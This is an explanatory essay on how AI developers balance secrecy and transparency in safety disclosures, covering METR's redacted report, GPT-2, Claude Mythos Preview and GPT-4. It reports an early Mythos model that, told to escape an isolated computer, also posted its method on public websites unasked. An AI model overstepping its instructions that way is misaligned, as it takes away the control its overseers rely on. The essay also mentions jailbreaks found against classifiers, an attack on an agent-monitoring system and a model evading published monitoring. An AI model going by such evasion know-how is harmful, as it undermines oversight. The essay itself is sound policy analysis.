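# Competitive secrecy and scientific transparency in AI safety disclosures

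## What developers withhold, from whom, and why

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told a UK House of Commons committee that a report on its research by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, is hard for others to verify because Anthropic cut parts of it. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called this loss "a trade-off".

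Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish a fair amount about safety but withhold some information. A new model usually comes with a system card, a document describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies also write risk reports, in which they argue that the danger from their models is at a stated level and give the evidence. Both are safety disclosures, as is anything a company tells a regulator in private about the same subjects, or tells an outside evaluator (a person or body outside the company that tests its models or judges its claims about risk). The companies mostly withhold the detail a reader would need to check their claims: how they built the model, exactly how they ran a test, and how fast work is going inside the company. They sometimes leave this detail out of the document and sometimes redact it, removing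 passages before others may read the rest.

The information developers might withhold falls into roughly eight kinds, each with a different value to a rival company, a person planning harm and a scientist.

| Kind of information | A rival could | An attacker could | A scientist could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | copy the design and skip the failed experiments | do little without the model itself | work out how much of an ability comes from scale |
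| Computing power | estimate costs and guess when the next model is due | do almost nothing | relate ability to resources and forecast the next step |
| Training data | buy or collect the same sources | plant corrupted text where the developer gathers data | check whether test questions were in the training set |
| Training methods | repeat the recipe | train a dangerous model, or undo safety training | repeat the experiment and trace a flaw to its cause |
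| Test methods and results | reuse the tests and see where it lags | pick the model most useful for harm, or lift hazardous test material | rerun the test and compare models |
| Safeguards | save the cost of inventing them | plan a way round them | look for holes before an attacker finds them |
| Incidents | use the news against a competitor | repeat a failure that nobody has fixed | count failures and warn other developers |
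| Pace of internal progress | learn what is working and hurry after it | judge what is worth stealing | forecast, and ask whether safety work is keeping up |

The danger of disclosure varies from row to row. Knowing how much computing power a company used gives an attacker almost nothing but helps a rival a good deal. Safeguards are closer to the reverse, because details about them can help an attacker, while a rival that copies a good safeguard arguably benefits everyone. A single reason for withholding the whole list should therefore raise some suspicion.

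Information that is useful to outsiders is often also sensitive. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) examine the benefits and risks of disclosure for models that companies use for their own research. Disclosing the share of computing power a company gives to those models would help outsiders predict what the models can do, but it would also expose the company's research strategy to competitors. For disclosures about safeguards, they also consider a reader that most discussions of secrecy leave out, the AI model itself. A model with bad aims could use a published description of the monitoring to evade it.

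### Three reasons for withholding

Companies give three reasons for withholding such information, and they tend to give them together. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld the size, hardware and training method of GPT-4 in 2023. White described the passages missing from the METR report as "highly commercially sensitive" and, in the same sentence, said they "could accelerate other AI developers". The reasons are meant to protect different people, and they don't justify the same amount of secrecy.

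Commercial loss is the simplest reason developers withhold information. A company spends money to learn something, and a rival who reads about it gets it for free. The harm falls on the company and its investors, and money could in principle compensate them.

The risk of misuse is a separate reason to withhold information. Someone could use a disclosure to build a weapon, break into a network or defeat a safeguard, which would harm the public whether or not the company lost money.

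The acceleration argument for withholding information is that disclosure speeds up other developers, which leaves less time for safety work and raises the risk for everyone. This argument also concerns public harm, but the harm comes through rivals rather than criminals. A published technique could speed up another company by saving it months of experiments. Disclosure could also speed up rivals by alarming them, even if it reveals no technique. Charnock and colleagues point out that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research.

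It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is withholding information to protect its commercial lead or to avoid accelerating the field, since both motives lead to the same redactions. The company's other behaviour should help distinguish its motives. A company worried about acceleration would probably restrain its own speed as well as its rivals'. A company worried about misuse would probably share its safeguards privately with competitors, who face the same attackers, while a company guarding its market position would be slower to do that.

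### Trade secrets

Information that developers withhold for commercial reasons can qualify as a trade secret. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A design that every competitor already uses fails this second condition, even if a company keeps its own copy locked away. Proper means include reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) and arriving at the same idea independently, so a rival that discovers the secret in either way has not stolen it.

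Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat those limits as part of the bargain. Secrecy lets an innovator recover an investment, and the law is based on the expectation that copying will take time roughly in proportion to what the innovation cost. Secrecy benefits society only where disclosure would prevent that recovery, and being first to market, or holding a patent or copyright, may be enough protection. They conclude that the scope of legitimate secrecy is much narrower than people commonly assume. Their subject is algorithms that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants and job candidates. Frontier models cost far more to train, and their developers' leads can last only months, so applying the conclusion to them requires a separate argument.

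Nobody can tell whether software qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, which may destroy the secret. Katyal (2019) observes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that most companies therefore just assert trade secrecy, even over information that may not qualify.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, ran into this difficulty when it sued in December 2025 over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", which matches the economic-value condition almost word for word. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law while the case continues. According to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency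 Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense*, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" did not show how its datasets differ from those of competitors. To show that, xAI would have had to describe them, at least to a judge under seal.

MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as seeing "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI will win. A federal appeals court heard the company's appeal on 18 November, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported no decision as of 28 November.

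Trade secret status protects an owner against theft. Even when a secret is genuine, a government can require companies to disclose it or let them redact it, as California's SB 53 does. The right choice depends on what the public would gain from reading the material.

### What outsiders could do with the details

Disclosure is useful mostly for the same reason as publishing other science, which is that others can check the results. A safety claim usually rests on a model's score on a test the company ran. Another laboratory can repeat the test only if it has the questions, the scoring method and the settings. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers tend to publish results with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them, and that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The overlap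 matters because a model that has already seen the questions may only be remembering the answers.

Outsiders also find mistakes. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers examined non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They found ways past them, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request), and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. But the testers had private access, so these examples support giving competent outsiders access more than they support publishing the details for everyone.

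Written arguments can benefit in the same way. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version of the report.

Developers are harder to compare through private access, because a reader has to see several companies' numbers and know that the companies measured the same thing. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert report that grew out of a request from Governor Gavin Newsom, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expect a "race to the top" once companies disclose their safety practices and third parties verify them, since a company that fell short would be easy to spot. This prediction depends on customers or regulators acting on what they spot. Common safety standards also need published material. An industry can hardly agree on what counts as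 an adequate test for help with biological weapons, for example, if each company's version of the test is private. In this case, though, the test material may itself be hazardous, and the people writing the standard may have to work from a restricted copy.

### Item, audience and time

Cofone and Strandburg write that disclosure "is not an all-or-nothing choice", and that the right balance varies with the type of information, the audience and the context. A frontier developer therefore has to decide which information to disclose, to whom and when.

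A company can disclose the same item in more or less detail. It could publish a normalised figure for its computing power, such as an index that starts at 100, instead of the actual allocation, and outsiders could still see whether internal use was growing quickly. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public summaries of this sort and giving the sensitive details to regulators, or to third parties who have signed confidentiality agreements.

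A developer can disclose information to one evaluator, a regulator, a legislature, other developers or everyone. METR (2026) read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 for its review, while the public got a redacted one. After Anthropic refused to give the Commons committee the material missing from METR's later report, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that a case for withholding something from publication "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to Parliament. He is logically right, because commercial loss and acceleration are reasons to keep information from competitors, and a committee is not a competitor. The remaining objection is that committees leak, which calls for evidence about their security.

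Confidential readers are only a partial remedy, because everyone else has to trust their judgement and a handful of people will miss things that a thousand would catch. Bommasani and colleagues think policy should often favour public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology. But developers can't publish information for scientists without also revealing it to competitors.

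Delaying disclosure can ease some of the conflict between secrecy and transparency. A company can tell auditors immediately how an internal model relates to its public ones and tell everyone else after a short delay. It can describe a security hole after the people responsible have fixed it. How long information should stay secret depends on the reason for withholding it, and an indefinite redaction is justified only if that reason will last. A commercial secret loses its value as rivals catch up, while instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades.

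### Could developers disclose more at no cost?

Bommasani and colleagues go further and argue that, for much of this information, companies do not yet face the trade-off. They "strongly believe" that neither individual companies nor the industry as a whole is "at the Pareto frontier", the economic term for the set of positions from which one cannot get more of one good thing without giving up some of another. A company inside the frontier can become more transparent without giving up anything else.

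A developer loses little or no competitive advantage by publishing what its competitors already know. General descriptions of a risk do not undermine security, especially if the risk has already appeared in other models. Companies also produce much of the relevant information for their own use, so sharing it takes little extra work. Yet in the 2024 edition of the transparency index, developers scored on average only 34% for openness about training data, 31% for openness about how they reduce risks, and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use.

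Those scores measure how little companies disclose, but the argument depends on how little disclosure would harm them. Low scores are consistent with the California view, but also with companies withholding information because disclosing it would do them significant harm.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted the training-data summaries required by AB 2013 "without apparent difficulty" while xAI was telling a court that the law destroys trade secrets. So some disclosure was easy for at least two of the largest developers. But Sokhansanj also calls both summaries high-level and general, OpenAI's especially, and they told outsiders rather little. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing. A summary under the law may name a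 dataset and the period of its collection, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

The California argument could be false for a given item for several reasons. Rivals may know less than outsiders suppose, and the developer itself may be unsure what they know. A rival who suspects that a method works gains from seeing it confirmed. Facts that are harmless separately can also be sensitive in combination. For example, a competitor might use a model's training cost, release date and scores to estimate how efficient the developer's methods have become. The recommendation to give sensitive commercial information to the government and not the public also depends on the government being able to keep it safe.

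The argument is therefore strongest for things like the methods behind widely used tests, general accounts of risk, and incidents whose causes the company has already fixed. It is much weaker for the pace of internal progress, which rivals do not know and very much want to know. That pace was the subject of the METR report that Anthropic redacted.

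## Withholding to prevent misuse: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

When OpenAI withheld a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019, it cited only the danger of misuse, and it was guessing at a harm that nobody had yet seen. Four years later, with GPT-4, it also cited competition. In April 2026, Anthropic cited misuse when it kept a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public, because the model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic had evidence of the danger, since it could point to thousands of flaws in real software.

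### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word of a text, using 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages. The model could continue an opening sentence for a page or more, and on familiar topics the result was reasonable about half the time. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information such as passwords). OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

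OpenAI did not expect to keep GPT-2 to itself for long. It wrote that some researchers could already reproduce the work, but that withholding the model would initially limit how many did so and give the field time to discuss it. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It then released the model in four sizes.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
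|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The full model could produce deceptive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

Outside partners studied the larger GPT-2 models before their public release. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. In another Cornell survey, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the gain of only 0.19 between the two largest models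 made it more inclined to release the full model.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 by training it further on chosen texts, then used it to generate propaganda for white supremacism, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Extremists could therefore have adapted the model, though the study did not show that any had.

Detection was the main defence available, and it wasn't accurate enough. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If a detector also misclassified 5% of human writing, a site with a million genuine posts a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them, compared with 100 at 99.99% accuracy.

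After the August release, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version and published the weights before OpenAI had published its own. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and got similar scores to OpenAI's on most standard datasets. The original GPT-2 paper gave few details of how OpenAI had cleaned its data, so they could not tell whether their own filtering matched, and their attempts to ask OpenAI's researchers were unsuccessful.

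Copying GPT-2 well was harder than their success suggests. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated the model and would release it. Leahy then reported in an *Addendum* that his version matched the original in most technical details but performed significantly worse.

By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no code written for the purpose and no actual cases. It conceded that it could not know of every threat. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence about whether the delay was worthwhile, because OpenAI would have seen none if the delay had worked, if the model was too poor to be worth misusing, or if the misuse went unnoticed.

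Some critics of the decision thought OpenAI had exaggerated. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. He was defending the staged release as practice, so his argument didn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous.

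Others accepted the danger but saw it as a reason to publish. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first said that such models were not dangerous, but when he published his own team's model, he argued that researchers need access to dangerous tools to guard against them. The Brown team agreed, because language models were then the best way to detect text generated by other language models.

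Clark later joined the critics. In *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), he looked back on "wild-eyed technologists" who had used GPT-2 to make "some very confident claims". Willison (2024) quotes him in *GPT-2 five years later* as saying that a forecaster can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for around $20, about 2,500 times less than the Brown students' estimate.

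### When publication helps attackers

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", that field's name for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics gave the field's standard reply, that attackers will find the flaw anyway and defenders need to know about it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that this reasoning carries over to AI. They proposed a way to assess whether a given publication helps attackers or defenders more, setting aside the other benefits of open science.

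Publication does little to help attackers who would discover the knowledge themselves or learn it from each other. Researchers often add that some other team will publish soon. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as a reason to publish, because everyone in a field could say the same. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. The ideas in a paper are most useful to a strong laboratory that had nearly developed them itself, while trained weights help people who could never have paid for the training. The people who gain most from a publication are therefore those skilled enough to apply it but not to have discovered it themselves.

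Disclosing a threat helps defenders only if they did not already know about it, enough of them work on it, a remedy exists, and they can distribute that remedy easily. Software flaws fit the last two conditions well. Programmers can often write a patch (a repair to the code) within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. When a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems in 2003, the only complete remedy he could offer was to replace them.

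AI misuse is often more like the locks, because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

The effect of publishing an attack method depends heavily on the defenders, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 groups would each carry out one attack with a new method if they could. Without publication, 60 of them work out the method independently, and unprepared defenders stop 10% of their attacks, so 54 succeed. With publication, 20 more groups can use the method, while the last 20 lack the skill even with the paper. But the defenders also read the paper and now stop half of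 all attacks, so 40 of the 80 succeed, 14 fewer than without publication.

If the other numbers stay the same but informed defenders can stop only 20% of attacks instead of 50%, perhaps because the method exploits a habit people can't easily give up, then 64 of the 80 attacks succeed, 10 more than under secrecy. In this example, publication lowers harm only if informed defenders can stop more than 32.5% of attacks.

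For GPT-2, the replications suggest that many groups could have got the model anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this by the most capable attackers, such as states, because many others have less talent and computing power. They also point out that rebuilding a model from a paper is far easier than coming up with the paper's ideas. The Brown students had both OpenAI's paper and Grover's code. Their success shows that withholding the weights delayed replication only briefly once the method was public, but it is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had withheld the method too.

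### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The danger was in software security, where publication usually favours defenders, but Anthropic had found far more flaws than anyone could fix quickly.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced 2 working exploits in several hundred attempts on flaws in Firefox. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment, although the target was a test version of the browser without some of its usual defences. Engineers with no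 security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the model would have greatly increased the number of people able to use such knowledge.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so that they could start repairing the most important software before similar models became widely available. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that a public release would have to wait for safeguards, and that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small set of companies.

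People outside this group could still read a lot about the model. Anthropic published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling to the public, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The same day, it published a risk report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers how the company monitored the model's training and how well the model could keep secrets. Some of the disclosures were unflattering. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* recounts a test from the system card in which researchers told an early version to try to escape from an isolated computer and contact one of them. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Outsiders learned of this from Anthropic and couldn't repeat the test without the model.

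The system card gave less detail about the abilities that had justified the restriction. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile review on a security blog, objects that the card's security section gives no count or list of newly found flaws and no false-positive rate. The claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws appeared only in Anthropic's announcements.

Carlini and colleagues had already acknowledged that withholding details made some of their claims hard to verify. They wrote that it would be irresponsible to describe the unrepaired flaws, which made up more than 99% of the total. As evidence of the model's reliability, they reported that human contractors had checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. They also promised to publish the details of the flaws mentioned in their post once the disclosure process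 was complete, at most 135 days after telling the people responsible for the software.

### Commitments to undisclosed flaws

Anthropic also published cryptographic commitments to the flaws and exploits it could not yet describe. A commitment lets someone prove later that they had a document on a certain date, without showing it at the time.

The method relies on a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write a second document that produces the same string.

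Anthropic wrote up each flaw, ran a standard hash function called SHA-3 on the text, and published only the resulting hash. Once the disclosure process is over, it publishes the text, and anyone can run SHA-3 on it and compare the hashes. If they match, Anthropic must have had exactly that text when it published the hash. Readers can also test the claim itself, which nobody could do in April, by checking whether the old version of the software had the flaw described.

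Until Anthropic publishes the text, though, a commitment shows very little. Carlini and colleagues admit that the files "could be empty". Even after publication, the commitment does not prove that a model, rather than a person, found the flaw. A company could also commit to a hundred guesses and reveal only the correct ones.

Anthropic's public ledger of commitments, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, addresses some of this. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a string from the ledger and marks the ones it withdraws, so readers can count the claims it never substantiated. Each hashed text also includes the original severity ratings, so the company cannot quietly change them later. The dates are less reliable, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the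 string (Anthropic, 2026). To prove the timing, an outsider needs a copy of the page saved by somebody else.

Outsiders used the ledger to check on Anthropic. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a security company, noticed that the ledger omitted the one numbered flaw in Anthropic's first report. VulnCheck also found that Anthropic claimed 88 published security advisories while its dashboard had shown only 27 repaired flaws for nearly three weeks. By November the dashboard listed the missing flaw, and Anthropic had lowered three of its totals, mostly because many findings turned out to be duplicates.

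### Objections to the restriction

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) raises the question of who decides which critical systems to defend first. One private company made that choice with limited staff and expertise, and if it missed something in the software of a hospital or a power grid, people who had no say would be harmed. Anthropic answered that defenders needed a head start and that those without access could begin with models already on sale, which were very good at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. This advice is useful, but it doesn't address the complaint that one company made the choice.

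The same essay questions whether Mythos Preview was much of an advance, because a security company called Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. If attackers could already find these flaws, withholding the model protected less than Anthropic implied. But anyone repeating a published example knows there is a flaw to find, which makes the search easier than the original one. Even if the smaller models had found the flaws without that advantage, this would not show that they could write exploits as well as Mythos Preview, which was the larger part of Anthropic's case.

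Secrecy also hindered the defenders it was meant to help. Glasswing partners understood that they had to keep their findings confidential. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that no entity should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Gizmodo reported in May 2026 that the company was loosening the rules to let partners share findings more widely.

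### Harm, time and checking

Anthropic could point to a much more concrete harm than OpenAI could. OpenAI could show that readers believed GPT-2's text and that extremists could adapt the model, but it had no victims to cite and no estimate of how much fake text would appear. Anthropic could report specific faults to the people who maintained the software. By November 2026, outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed. Anthropic had hired those firms, so the 629 flaws that maintainers had repaired are better evidence that the problems were real. It is still unclear how much damage a public release in April would have done.

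Withholding gained limited time in both cases. OpenAI kept its full model private for less than nine months, and the Brown copy was public before OpenAI released the original. Staged releases can fail much sooner. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days later. Anthropic expected models like Mythos Preview to spread, so the benefit of the restriction depended on the repairs made in the meantime.

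Those repairs have been slow. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the first figures to a public security mailing list in May. They showed that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of repairs to 97. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 repairs, so the share with a known repair had risen from 6% to 12%. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check reports and write patches, and Techzine reports that some maintainers asked it to slow down. All of the flaws in the May figure had passed the 135-day mark by early October. Some were probably duplicates, but hundreds must have reached it with no repair that Anthropic knew of. A fixed deadline puts pressure on maintainers, but when it arrives before the patch, the company must either describe a flaw that attackers can still use or keep it secret for longer than planned.

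Outsiders could run the smaller versions of GPT-2, see how quality improved with size, and build the full model from the paper if they had $50,000. Nobody outside Glasswing could do anything similar with Mythos Preview, but outsiders could check individual claims about it after the fact. OpenAI had offered no comparable way to check its fears about fake text.

Both companies also decided themselves which outsiders got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, proposed giving that decision to a neutral "staged release board". Auditors who depend on a developer for access may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering findings, and a board would remove that worry.

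## The GPT-4 technical report and its promise of outside advice

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a long paper, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), that left out almost everything about how it had built the model. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it had at least published the method. This time, OpenAI wrote that "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, the report contained no further details about GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, computing power, training data, training method "or similar".

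In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to outsiders who could help it weigh competitive and safety concerns against "the scientific value of further transparency". Their role would be to give independent advice on disclosure, which is different from testing a model for dangers. The passage doesn't name the advisers, give a date, or commit OpenAI to publishing or following their advice.

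### What OpenAI disclosed

The report describes GPT-4's construction in a few lines that would also have fitted several rival models. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. OpenAI trained it on public internet data and licensed data to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

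OpenAI said much more about performance. It published scores on more than 30 exams and coding tests, and explained how it had predicted some of GPT-4's results from far smaller models. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and loss tends to fall smoothly as developers spend more computing power on training. OpenAI trained small models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and fitted a curve to their losses:

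$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $C$ is computing power, $L$ is the loss, and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's computing power shortly after the training run began, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. The prediction for one group of 23 problems was accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

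Predictions like these matter for safety because a developer that knows roughly what a model will be able to do can prepare for it. But OpenAI's charts give computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not how much computing power was used. Another laboratory could learn that such predictions were possible but could not repeat this one. OpenAI also published the predictions together with the results, so outsiders could not verify which came first. A public hash commitment, like the ones Anthropic later used for software flaws, would have let them check this with almost no extra effort by OpenAI.

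OpenAI was more open about the dangers. Its *GPT-4 System Card* describes how more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity probed early versions of the model. Without safeguards, GPT-4 gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than earlier models had. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. The card even lists the biases in OpenAI's choice of experts, most of whom had ties to English-speaking Western countries.

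Stanford CRFM, a university research centre, recorded GPT-4's disclosures item by item in *OpenAI* (2024). The record gives OpenAI no credit for reproducible tests of unintentional harm, because the system card did not describe the prompts precisely enough for anyone else to run them.

### Competition before safety

The report gives both competition and safety as reasons for secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told journalists that competition mattered more. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says …* (Kahn, 2023), he said that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became able to do a great deal of harm. In an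 April clip, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he said that the technology was still "in the competitive phase".

On Sutskever's account, then, safety was a reason for OpenAI to get into the habit of secrecy, but it did not justify most of the secrecy around GPT-4 itself. The habit is defensible, since a company that publishes everything until its methods become dangerous will by then have revealed most of what others need to copy them. But this argument concerns future models, and someone who read only the technical report would probably have given the safety reason more weight than OpenAI's own chief scientist did.

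"Safety" is also ambiguous here. Sutskever explained it as the danger of misuse, while the system card lists "acceleration" among the risks OpenAI had explored. Concern about speeding up the field would be a safety reason to withhold even the amount of computing power used.

Vincent asked whether OpenAI also withheld details of the training data because they might expose it to copyright claims. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material, which does not prove that it contained any. But a company worried about lawsuits would have little reason to disclose that concern in a technical report.

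Critics mostly objected that nobody outside OpenAI could now study the model properly. Ben Schmidt, of the data company Nomic AI, told Vincent that people need to know what a model learned from to work out where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car trained without any experience of snow. Sasha Luccioni, of the AI company Hugging Face, called closed models "essentially dead-ends in science" in a *Nature* article excerpted by Library Learning Space. Sutskever acknowledged "merit" in the idea that wider study helps people develop safeguards, and OpenAI had given some academic institutions access to its systems. But access to a model lets researchers see how it behaves, not the training data Schmidt was asking about.

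Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy. But she objected to individual companies making such decisions and thought independent third parties should have a larger role. OpenAI's promise of outside advice partly addressed her objection, at least in principle.

### Why a test score depends on the training data

Suppose two models each score 80% on a test of 100 questions. Model A saw none of the questions in training. Model B saw 50 of them with their answers, gets those 50 right from memory, and gets 30 of the other 50 right. On new questions, a user should expect A to be right 80% of the time and B 60%. A reader who has only the published scores would think the models equally good, but anyone with B's training data could remove the 50 familiar questions and see the difference.

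Researchers call this problem contamination. It can mislead people about a model's safety as well as its ability. A model trained on the dangerous requests in a safety test may refuse those requests but comply with new ones.

GPT-4's performance on programming problems shows how large the effect can be. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* recounts how Horace He, an engineer, gave the model easy problems from Codeforces, a coding contest website. GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Its training data mostly ended in September 2021. In AI Snake Oil's own tests with problems from around that date, GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September and none published after 12 September.

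OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent Codeforces contests, rather than old problems that could have inflated its result, and reported a rating below the 5th percentile. The professional exam scores, which drew most of the attention, are more doubtful.

OpenAI checked whether test questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data, which only it could do because outsiders had no access to that data. It took three random strings of 50 characters from each question and searched the training data for them. On the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, 39% of the questions matched, yet GPT-4's estimated score rose from 163 to 169 when they were removed. On HumanEval, 25% matched, and the score fell only from 67.0% to 65.6%. Removing the matches raised scores about as often as it lowered them, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect.

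That conclusion depends on the quality of the search. AI Snake Oil points out that the search would have missed a question whose names and numbers had been changed, and OpenAI acknowledged that small differences could hide a match. OpenAI also did not check the smaller dataset from the human-feedback stage, where it thought contamination was unlikely. OpenAI may well have been right about the exams, but outsiders who doubted its method could not run a better one because they did not have the data.

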